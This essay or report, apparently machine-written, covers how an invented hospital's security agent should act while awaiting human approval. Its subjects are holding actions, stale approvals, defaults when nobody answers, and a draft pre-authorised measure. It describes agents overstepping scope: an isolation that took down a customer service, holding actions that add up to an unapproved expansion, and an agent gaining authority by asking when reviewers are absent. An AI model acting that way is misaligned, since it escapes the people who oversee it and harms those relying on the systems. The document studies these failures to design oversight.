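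*Parallax* (2026) describes a design in which an agent saves a system's state before any destructive step. It adds that the saved state can undo only changes within that system. An agent can restore a file but can't take back an email. Likewise, restoring the hospital's network wouldn't undo harm to the patient.

Kang and colleagues give an invented example in which a reversible action still causes harm. An agent sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, mistakes this approved migration for ransomware and isolates the server, which takes down a service that customers use. In the audit that follows, the agent passes the check on reversal but fails the check on scope, because nobody had entered the migration in the agent's limits. This is another reason to keep clinical servers off-limits, however quickly staff can reconnect them.

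### What delay costs

Suppose an intruder controls *N*₀ machines and the number doubles every *T* minutes. After *t* minutes the intruder controls

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If two machines are affected at the start and the number doubles every 10 minutes, 16 are affected after half an hour. If a holding action lengthens the doubling time to 30 minutes, only four are affected after the same wait. The table shows the numbers for other waits in a segment of 40 machines.

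| Time until a person answers | Doubling every 10 minutes | Doubling every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 6 | about 3 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | all 40 | 8 |
| 75 minutes | all 40 | about 11 |

The holding action increases the time the intruder needs to take the whole segment from about 43 minutes to about 130. If the agent spends the first ten minutes deciding before starting it, the intruder has about six machines after half an hour instead of four.

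Slowing the spread can help more than removing a few machines. Suppose eight machines are infected and the agent isolates five, the most the hospital allows. If the other three keep spreading the infection at the old rate, the intruder will be back to eight machines in about 14 minutes. Isolating five therefore gives the engineer about that much extra time, unless the agent catches every infected machine.

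An agent needs much less certainty to justify a holding action than to justify the expansion that the action stands in for. Suppose the hospital suffers 10 units of harm for each machine the intruder reaches, and 20 units from the work disrupted by slowing the traffic for half an hour. If the intrusion is real, the slowdown saves 12 machines and so prevents 120 units of harm. It is therefore justified whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 20/120, or about 17%. An agent that followed this reasoning would slow the ward's traffic for many false alarms, so the hospital would need to count the false alarms too.

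The numbers are invented, and real intrusions don't spread this smoothly. An intruder may stay on one machine for an hour and then compromise twenty at once.

### How fast intruders and people are

Security companies usually measure breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes, with the fastest at 4 minutes. These figures cover only the first move, so they can't be used as doubling times.

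Data theft can be just as fast. CrowdStrike saw data leaving one network within four minutes of the first access. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In such a case, isolating workstations while the engineer decides may protect the rest of the network, but it comes too late to stop the theft.

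A minor alert can also turn serious almost at once. Criminal groups often break in and then pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But in the same investigations, the median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days, and 122 days for espionage. Another 15 minutes of waiting usually makes little difference against an intruder who has been in the network for four months.

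People respond too slowly to stop fast attacks. A Prophet Security survey found that investigating one alert takes about 75 minutes on average. In a SANS survey on attacks against user accounts, which Greene (2026) presents, 68% of organisations detect such attacks within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. ReliaQuest, which sells automation for containing threats, says organisations can contain a threat within 4 minutes using automation, compared with 16 hours by hand. The 16 hours is given as a maximum in one part of its press release and an average in another.

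The hospital needs to know how long its own on-call engineer takes to answer an escalation request, which none of these figures measures. The time is probably shorter than 75 minutes, because the agent has already gathered the evidence. The hospital can measure it by paging its engineers with practice requests at night, and should set the length of its holding actions by the slow answers rather than the average.

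### Pausing one action while the rest continues

An agent that runs one step at a time stops working when a step needs approval. In non-blocking approval, only that step stops. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe how this works in a commercial system for managing work orders, where 20 of the agent's 85 tools require approval:

1. The software saves the proposed action with all its details and sends a request to the approver.
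2. It gives the agent a reference number for the request and an estimated waiting time.
3. The agent turns to other tasks.
4. When the answer arrives, the software either carries out the saved action or gives the agent the reason for refusal.

While the request to isolate 12 workstations is pending, the hospital's agent can read new alerts, save logs and update its forecast. It mustn't start anything that assumes the answer will be yes. Suppose it plans to isolate the 12 and then release two of the first five because those two now look clean. If it releases the two early and the engineer refuses the request, the hospital will have less protection than before the agent asked.

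*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), a system that divides work among several agents, records which tasks depend on which results. A task can start only after a reviewer has accepted every result it needs, while independent tasks continue. The hospital's software could likewise record that the release depends on the approval.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent running several processes at once may take a harmful action before a slower process that checks for harm can stop it. A holding action should therefore go through the same outside check as any other command, even when time is short.

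Several processes may also reach the same conclusion and ask the same question. In *Faramesh*, a company's prototype for controlling agents' actions, identical requests wait for a single answer (Fatmi, 2026). With this design, the engineer would get only one call. In a stress test, 500 processes waiting on one action all received the same decision within milliseconds of the approval.

### Checking again before acting

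Pan and Hou's software resumes the exact action the approver saw, but the facts behind the approval can change during the wait. In cloud systems, another process may replace access keys or retire a machine, so the software in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) checks whether the live system still matches the approved conditions before acting. Under the design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), approval to pay an invoice lapses if the company has since blocked the supplier.

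*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a self-repairing online marketplace. Every approval in the main test was correct when given, but eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid, depending on the system. The approver was a fixed rule, not a person, and a step doesn't correspond to a set number of minutes, so we can infer little about a hospital from these rates.

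Their remedy is to estimate how long each approval will last. Ignoring some safeguards, the estimate is

time the approval stays valid = distance from the limit / recent rate of change

Suppose the engineer would accept isolating the 12 workstations as long as no more than six are in use. Three are in use now, and the number has been changing by about one every five minutes. The approval should then last (6 − 3) / 0.2 = 15 minutes, counted from 02:10, when the agent collected the facts, not from when the engineer tapped "approve".

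With this check, the share of invalid approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%. Part of the fall may come from the check blocking more actions, including good ones. The estimate also depends on the near future resembling the recent past, so it fails if four nurses log in together at the start of a ward round. The hospital's software should therefore use the estimate only to decide when a request needs updating, and count the users again just before it isolates anything.

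A check that is too strict can be as bad as no check. Fatmi's prototype ties each decision to the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the system's state, and refuses the action if either has changed. If that fingerprint covered the hospital's whole network, it would change every second during an attack and no approval would take effect. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) states that a good repair must refuse outdated approvals while still applying current ones. The hospital should limit the fingerprint to the few facts that matter, such as who is using each workstation, whether it still shows the signs of intrusion, and whether the contractor has called back.

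If one of those facts changes before the engineer answers, the agent should amend the request and mark the change. Suppose a nurse sits down at one of the nine unused workstations at 02:18. The agent can remove that machine from the list without ringing the phone again, because the request has become smaller. If it adds a machine, it should send a new alert, because the engineer may already have read the old list.

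### When holding actions add up to an expansion

The main danger is that the agent uses holding actions to achieve something nobody has approved. Hossain and colleagues, whose invoice example appeared earlier, call this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure.

Boboila and colleagues tested an agent against an attacker who kept logging back in with a stolen password. The agent's fixed rules ended each session but didn't get rid of the attacker, and the cycle would have continued indefinitely. Ending one session is a small interruption, but if the account belongs to a nurse, ending every session has the same effect on her as disabling the account, which the hospital's agent has no authority to do.

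Different steps can also combine. Imagine the hospital had authorised its agent to slow traffic on ordinary workstations. While it waits, the agent isolates five workstations for 45 minutes and halves the speed of 30 others. If a workstation at half speed counts as half offline, the total compares with the request as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Workstation-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating five | 5 × 45 | 225 |
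| Slowing 30 | 0.5 × 30 × 45 | 675 |
| Both together | | 900 |
| The request: isolating 12 for an hour | 12 × 60 | 720 |

Each holding action is narrower than the step awaiting the engineer's approval, but together they disrupt more work than that step would. The narrowness test should therefore apply to their combined effect.

Two kinds of limit help, one on renewals and one on total effect. A limit on renewals might allow each holding action to run for 15 minutes and the agent to renew it twice, which gives the engineer 45 minutes. After that, the agent must request any further renewal (see the section on triggers), and the next section covers what happens if nobody answers. A limit on total effect caps the disruption from everything the agent is doing at once, and a program outside the agent should keep the count. The hospital also needs a cap for each ward, because three workstations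 are a small share of the hospital's total but may be all that ward 6 has.

An intruder who learns about the 45 minutes can stay inactive until they are over. That is a good reason to keep the exact figures secret and to make sure a person has looked at the incident before the last renewal ends.

### Would strict limits make the agent useless?

A strict agent may not achieve much against the fastest attacks. It can isolate five workstations while the intruder takes a sixth, and by the time an engineer is awake, its request may no longer match the state of the network. An agent that must also count workstation-minutes and check every ward's cap seems better suited to slower attacks.

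The agent's limited authority is what slows it down. The checks add little delay, since ordinary software can do the arithmetic in a fraction of a second. Slankamenac, in the IT-Online article, would let an agent isolate a single laptop within seconds when the evidence is clear, and wants the organisation's leaders to accept that perhaps one or two per cent of such actions will be mistakes that someone reverses by hand. At that rate, a hospital agent that took 200 holding actions a year would make two to four mistakes. The hospital might well accept that on ordinary workstations in return for a higher limit. But the one or two per cent is his illustration of what leaders might tolerate, so the hospital would have to measure its own agent's error rate.

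BlueSTAR provides some evidence that a limited agent can be effective. It chooses only from a fixed list of actions, and Boboila and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack on two realistic practice networks. In one attack, the signs were too faint for fixed rules to catch. The agent lost all five targets it was defending when it used the rules alone, but kept all five when a language model also chose from the list. However, that list includes blocking accounts, which the hospital's agent may not do, and the practice networks had no staff who might need a patient's records at 02:10.

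The calculation of delay suggests that a hospital could give its agent more power without much more risk by letting it slow every ordinary workstation a little while it waits. This affects more machines than isolating five and does less harm to each user, so it may be the better authority to grant. None of these studies measured how much such a step slows an intruder. The hospital would have to test it on a copy of its network, with the pump controller left out, and compare the time gained with how long its engineers take to answer.

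## When no human responds

Suppose nobody answers the agent's request by its 02:25 deadline. The engineer's phone may be muted, or the intruder may have taken down the paging system. The hospital needs a default on silence, an outcome fixed in advance for a request that nobody answers in time. If it hasn't chosen one, the outcome will depend on whatever the software happens to do.

Half an hour later, the last renewal of the agent's holding actions also runs out. If "no answer means no" applies to renewals too, the first five workstations go back on the network with the intruder still on them. The hospital should set the default so that silence blocks new measures but leaves existing isolations in place until somebody is on shift to decide.

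### Six possible defaults

| Default on silence | What happens to the 12 workstations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | They stay connected | The intruder can keep spreading |
| Approval | The agent isolates them | Anyone who can keep the engineer from answering can get a request approved |
| Waiting without limit | They stay connected and the request stays open | The exposure is the same as under refusal, and somebody may approve an outdated request at 07:00 |
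| Another reviewer | They stay connected while a second phone rings | The second person may be asleep too |
| A safe state chosen in advance | They stay connected while the agent keeps its five isolations, reads logs and starts nothing new | The safe state may not stop the spread |
| A pre-authorised measure | The agent isolates those that meet conditions somebody approved months ago | Nobody may have foreseen this kind of intrusion |

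Calling another reviewer only postpones the choice, because the hospital still has to decide what happens if the last person on the list doesn't answer.

In a safe state, a system usually does less. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on using operations research to control AI systems, recommends that a system leaving the conditions it was tested for should narrow its range of actions, return to conservative policies or defer to people. That works well when an agent's own actions are the main danger, but the hospital's agent is also meant to stop the intruder, and it can't do that by doing less.

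Treating silence as approval is hard to defend for any expansion of the agent's measures. If the hospital is content for a step to go ahead without an answer, it can approve that step in advance, with conditions and limits.

### What current systems do

Published guidance mostly favours refusing a request when nobody answers. In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers who build controls for agents, the default is to deny a request if the reviewer has not answered within 300 seconds. Microsoft describes a limit of 300 seconds or more as typical in production. Developers can change the default to approval, but Microsoft calls this rare, because an action that could go ahead without an answer would hardly have needed approval. At the hospital, a five-minute limit would end the request at 02:15, probably before the engineer had reached the contractor.

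AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds an intermediate step. When a request times out, the software can notify a second reviewer, refer the request to management or fall back on a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". AWS lists approval workflows without a time-out among its anti-patterns because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are away. AWS's companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting. A hospital that did this could notice unanswered requests before an attack.

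Many working products seem to wait indefinitely for a human's answer, which AWS warns against. For *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested ten agent frameworks, or "harnesses", by hand. Five showed how they treat an unanswered request, and four of those wait without limit. This is only a rough sign of common practice, because the count comes from Joshi's own notes, which don't record versions or dates. These are also mostly tools whose user is normally at the screen. If a coding agent waits all night, its user loses a night's work, but if the hospital's agent waits, the hospital could lose the network segment.

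Some systems are designed to wait. In Tallam's architecture, an escalated task resumes only when a person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow responds.

Even an unlimited wait can end by accident. On one AWS service for running agents, an agent that stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes. Joshi describes a program that restarted while a request was still open. As it shut down, the program answered the request with "cancel", which the software treated as a refusal.

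Buyers may struggle to find out which default a product uses. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about AI agents and found that seven described escalation clearly and 43 partially. The hospital can check by leaving a test request unanswered overnight.

### Does an automatic refusal answer for the person?

Joshi objects to a time-out followed by refusal because it "answers for the person". The engineer never saw the request to isolate the 12 workstations, so the engineer didn't refuse it. In Joshi's own framework, running software never answers an approval request by itself. Joshi also lists waiting indefinitely but sending one reminder as an option.

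The objection is right about the record. A second engineer who opens the incident at 02:40 and reads "refused at 02:25" may assume that a colleague had a reason, such as a call from the contractor. The agent can draw the same wrong conclusion and treat the intrusion as harmless. Joshi also warns that a model may work around a refusal that doesn't identify who refused or indicate that nobody was there.

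But waiting has the same effect on the network as refusing, since the 12 workstations stay connected either way. The hospital can answer most of the objection by recording the request as expired instead of refused. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, which treats an unanswered request as denied after a fixed time but doesn't attribute the denial to any individual.

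Joshi accepts automatic refusal when nobody is there to ask, as with a scheduled job. The software should then immediately refuse any action that needs a person's approval and give the reason. The hospital's case falls between attended and unattended operation, because nobody is watching the screen at 02:10 but a phone call may wake somebody. The software should call first and treat the agent as unattended only if the calls fail.

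The hospital also needs a rule for late answers. Suppose the engineer wakes at 03:30 and taps "approve" on the message from 02:10. Fatmi's prototype would check the action again before carrying it out. If the request has expired, the hospital should also show the engineer a new one, because the reasons for asking may have changed.

### When refusal leaves the hospital undefended

The hardest objection to refusal by default is that a protective agent is meant to stop harm, and the harm continues while nobody answers. An office agent's email can wait for a reply, but an intruder in the hospital's network carries on. In the previous section's example, an intrusion that doubled every ten minutes filled the segment in about 43 minutes. An intruder who knows that silence means refusal also has a good reason to disable the paging system first, because the agent will then stay within its limit of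 five for the rest of the night.

If silence counts as approval instead, a different attacker can exploit it. Someone who wants the hospital offline could fake an intrusion, block the agent's pages to staff, and wait for the agent to disconnect the wards.

It would also reward the agent for asking at the wrong time. Suppose that reviewers who answer approve half of all requests.

| When the agent asks | Chance that somebody answers | Requests approved if silence means approval | Requests approved if silence means refusal |
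|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 98% | 51% | 49% |
| 03:00 | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| While the paging system is down | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If silence means approval, an agent can gain authority most easily by asking when nobody is there. This can happen without the agent planning it, because if the vendor tunes the agent to contain intrusions quickly, the tuning may favour whatever behaviour gets requests approved, including sending them at 03:00. If silence means refusal, the agent can gain authority only by reaching a person, which is what the hospital wants.

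In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) gives each agent a budget for its actions. A rejected or expired request deducts 20% of what the action would have used, to stop agents from testing their limits with a flood of requests. This could backfire for a protective agent, since a night of unanswered requests would use up the budget it needs to ask again in the morning.

A smaller measure can be a third choice besides refusing or approving an expansion. The expansion in the earlier off-switch example was worth +10 if the intrusion was real and −40 if it wasn't. Suppose the hospital has also approved a smaller measure that leaves every occupied workstation connected and is worth +6 or −4 in the same two cases.

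| Response to silence | 70% chance that the intrusion is real | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out the whole request | −5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Carry out the smaller measure | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |

The smaller measure beats doing nothing in all three columns, and it beats the whole request whenever the chance of a real intrusion is below 90%. Above 90%, the hospital loses some protection if the agent takes only the smaller measure, but the agent's estimate may be too high, as in the off-switch example.

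An agent also shouldn't treat silence as proof of an attack. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the intrusion is real, the engineer misses 20% of pages even when nobody blocks them, and one real intruder in ten blocks the pages. Silence will then follow 28% of real intrusions and 20% of false alarms, so an unanswered page raises the probability of a real intrusion from 70% to only about 77%.

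A paging system that fails its own test is more worrying, but a broken network switch could cause both the failure and some of the strange log-ins. A person needs to know in either case, so the hospital could put a receiver at the switchboard that sounds an alarm if the defence system's once-a-minute signal stops. An intruder who cut the line would then set off the alarm.

### How much backup reviewers help

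If each reviewer answers in time with probability *a*, and their absences are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers answers is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If each reviewer answers 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one answers is 96% with two reviewers and 99.2% with three. But a single cause, such as a failed phone network or an attack timed for a public holiday, can keep everyone from answering. Suppose that happens on one night in ten. For each reviewer still to answer 80% of the time overall, they must answer about 89% of the time on the other nights.

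| Reviewers called | Independent absences | Nobody reachable on one night in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 90.0% |

Because of the shared cause, a fourth reviewer adds almost nothing, and adding more can't raise the figure above 90%. The hospital would gain more from a reviewer who doesn't depend on the same phones and sleeping hours. The night manager is awake and in the building, and could hear an alarm that doesn't use the hospital network. An outside security firm in another time zone would also be awake, although its staff would know less about ward 6.

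Whether the software calls people in turn or all at once also matters. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of answering within five minutes and an 80% chance within 15. If the software rings three people in turn for five minutes each, somebody answers 87.5% of the time. Ringing all three for the full 15 minutes raises that to 99.2% but wakes everyone for every request. A compromise is to start calling a second person after five minutes while the first phone keeps ringing.

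Some systems, including Microsoft's software, can require a set number of reviewers to approve. If two of three must answer, the chance of a decision in time falls from 99.2% to 89.6%, and if both of two must answer, it is 64%. The hospital might accept a lower chance for disconnecting the pump controller, but not for disconnecting an unused workstation.

A person can acknowledge a request without deciding anything, as when an engineer taps "I'm on it" at 02:12 and falls asleep again. After an acknowledgement, the software should therefore pause its calls to other responders for no more than a few minutes. For agents that hand control back to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the time to acknowledgement separately from the time until the person is competently in control, and recording what the agent did during the delay.

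### A car that stops when the driver doesn't take over

Car regulators have already set a default for when a driver doesn't respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. When the driver must take back control, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop.

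Regulators set the requirements for this manoeuvre before any such car went on sale, so the car doesn't have to infer what an unresponsive driver would have wanted. The regulation also makes an answer more likely. Under United Nations text amending it, the car must, as soon as it issues the demand, suspend any built-in display the driver is using for something else. The hospital could likewise hold back routine alarms on the engineer's phone while an escalation request is open.

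The default also has to suit what the system is allowed to do. A 2022 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimum-risk manoeuvre. If the hospital lets its agent isolate 15 workstations instead of five, it should at the same time review what the agent does when no one responds.

A hospital network has no safe state comparable to a stopped car. A stopped car can still cause a crash, but stopping is usually safer than driving on with nobody in control. If the agent disconnects the whole network, the pumps may lose their controller, and if it leaves everything connected, the intruder may reach them. The manoeuvre also ends the car's own activity, whereas the agent would be taking further steps against somebody else. And the driver is already in the car, while the engineer is at home in bed.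 Regulation 157 therefore supports fixing the response in advance, but it doesn't establish what the hospital's response should be.

### Acting for an owner who can't be reached

Under the legal doctrine of agency of necessity, a person looking after someone else's property in an emergency can take steps that legally bind the owner without the owner's authority. A Thomson Reuters law textbook gives four conditions: the owner has entrusted the property to the person, the step is a commercial necessity, contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the person acts in good faith in the owner's interest.

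The Court of Appeal decided *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920, usually cited as 1921) on the third condition. The railway had agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather delayed the ship for three days, according to LawTeacher's *an agency may arise by necessity contract law essay*. The railway later sold the tomatoes without asking their owner, and it lost the case because it could have asked.

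The UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) describes an older case, *Cargo ex Argos*, in which a ship's master had authority to act without instructions. The ship brought petroleum to Le Havre late in the Franco-Prussian war, when the port was full of munitions and had banned the landing of flammable cargo. Nobody collected the petroleum, so the master took it back to London, and the shipowners recovered the freight for the return voyage. The judges said that he would not have had this authority if he could have obtained instructions.

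These cases suggest that an emergency shouldn't be enough to widen the hospital agent's authority if the agent hasn't tried to reach anyone. The LawTeacher essay describes another case, in which a dealer sold a customer's furs during a war and claimed necessity. The claim failed because the furs were gaining value and the customer was willing to wait. Likewise, the agent shouldn't widen its measures just because no one has replied if dealing with the harm can wait until morning.

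Writers often cite the House of Lords' *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981) for agency of necessity, but it fits a different situation. Salvors took about 15,400 tonnes of wheat off a stranded ship and paid to store it in Manila to keep it from spoiling. The owner knew about the storage and asked for nothing. Lee and See report in *Rethinking Unjust Enrichment, Bailment and Necessity* that the salvors had a right to charge the owner for their reasonable expenses. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, this kind of recovery rests on bailment, the law on holding another person's goods, and doesn't require an agency of necessity.

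*The Winson* is thus closer to a case where an engineer reads the agent's message and doesn't reply. The salvors went on protecting what they already held. By analogy, the agent could keep its five isolations in place, but the case gives little support for adding a sixth.

These comparisons have limits too. A court decides afterwards, with evidence from both sides, whether the emergency was real, whereas the agent at 02:25 would be judging its own emergency. Courts can make a railway pay for tomatoes, but money is a poor remedy for a missed dose, and the agent has no money to pay. An attacker, unlike bad weather, can also fake the danger and cut off the owner, deliberately meeting two of the four conditions.

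Brown (1992) writes in *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* that the doctrine's rules come from so many sources that nobody has formed them into one coherent body of law. The doctrine also grew out of the powers of shipmasters, who often had no way to ask, whereas the hospital can put the question to its staff months before an emergency.

### A pre-authorised measure for the hospital

The hospital and the following draft are both invented. Software outside the agent makes the calls and checks every condition, so the agent can't claim that nobody answered.

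| Part | Text of the measure |
|---|---|
| Silence | The software has rung the on-call engineer, a second engineer and the night manager for 15 minutes, over at least two separate networks. Nobody has approved or refused the request. |
| Evidence | Logs that the agent can't edit show a log-in from the suspect account on each workstation. The maintenance calendar shows no work in the segment. |
| Urgency | The suspect account has reached at least one new machine in the last 15 minutes. |
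| Permitted step | The agent may isolate workstations on the approved list that nobody has used for 30 minutes. |
| Limit | Ten workstations beyond the usual five, once per incident, and never the last connected workstation on a ward. |
| Exclusions | Clinical servers, firewall rules, accounts and patient records stay off-limits. |
| End | The extra authority ends at 06:45, when the day engineer starts work, or as soon as any reviewer ends it. Isolated machines stay isolated until a person reconnects them, and the night manager can reconnect one that a ward needs. |
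| Report | The software reports each isolation to all three reviewers at once, keeps calling every ten minutes and prints a list at the switchboard. The day engineer receives the full record, including every unanswered call. |
| Approval | The heads of IT security and nursing sign the measure. It lapses after six months unless they renew it. |

At 02:25, the agent could isolate the nine unused workstations in its request if they pass a fresh check. The three on ward 6 and the pump controller would stay connected. The suspect account would still work, so the intruder could continue through those three workstations. Isolating the other nine would slow the intrusion but might not stop it. If the contractor had forgotten to enter the job in the calendar, the hospital would lose nine idle workstations for the rest of the night, which it could tolerate.

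The hospital could loosen or tighten any line of the draft. Allowing the agent to disable the suspect account would stop more intrusions, but the engineers may need that account to undo the damage. Requiring a malicious file as evidence would prevent most mistakes with contractors, but it would have ruled out all 12 workstations in the request. Before making these choices, the signatories should test the draft against last year's incidents, including the false alarms. They should also hold a drill in which the reviewers are told not to answer.

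The agent still has an incentive to ask when nobody is there, because it gains something if nobody answers. That gain is limited to ten unused workstations, once, with a report that somebody will read in the morning. A reviewer who does answer can refuse, which blocks the measure for the rest of the incident unless a person changes that decision.

Engineers may also become less likely to answer a call at night once they know that the software will do something sensible without them. The hospital should count how often the measure takes effect. If it runs three times in a winter, the signatories shouldn't raise the limit of ten until they know why nobody answered the phone.
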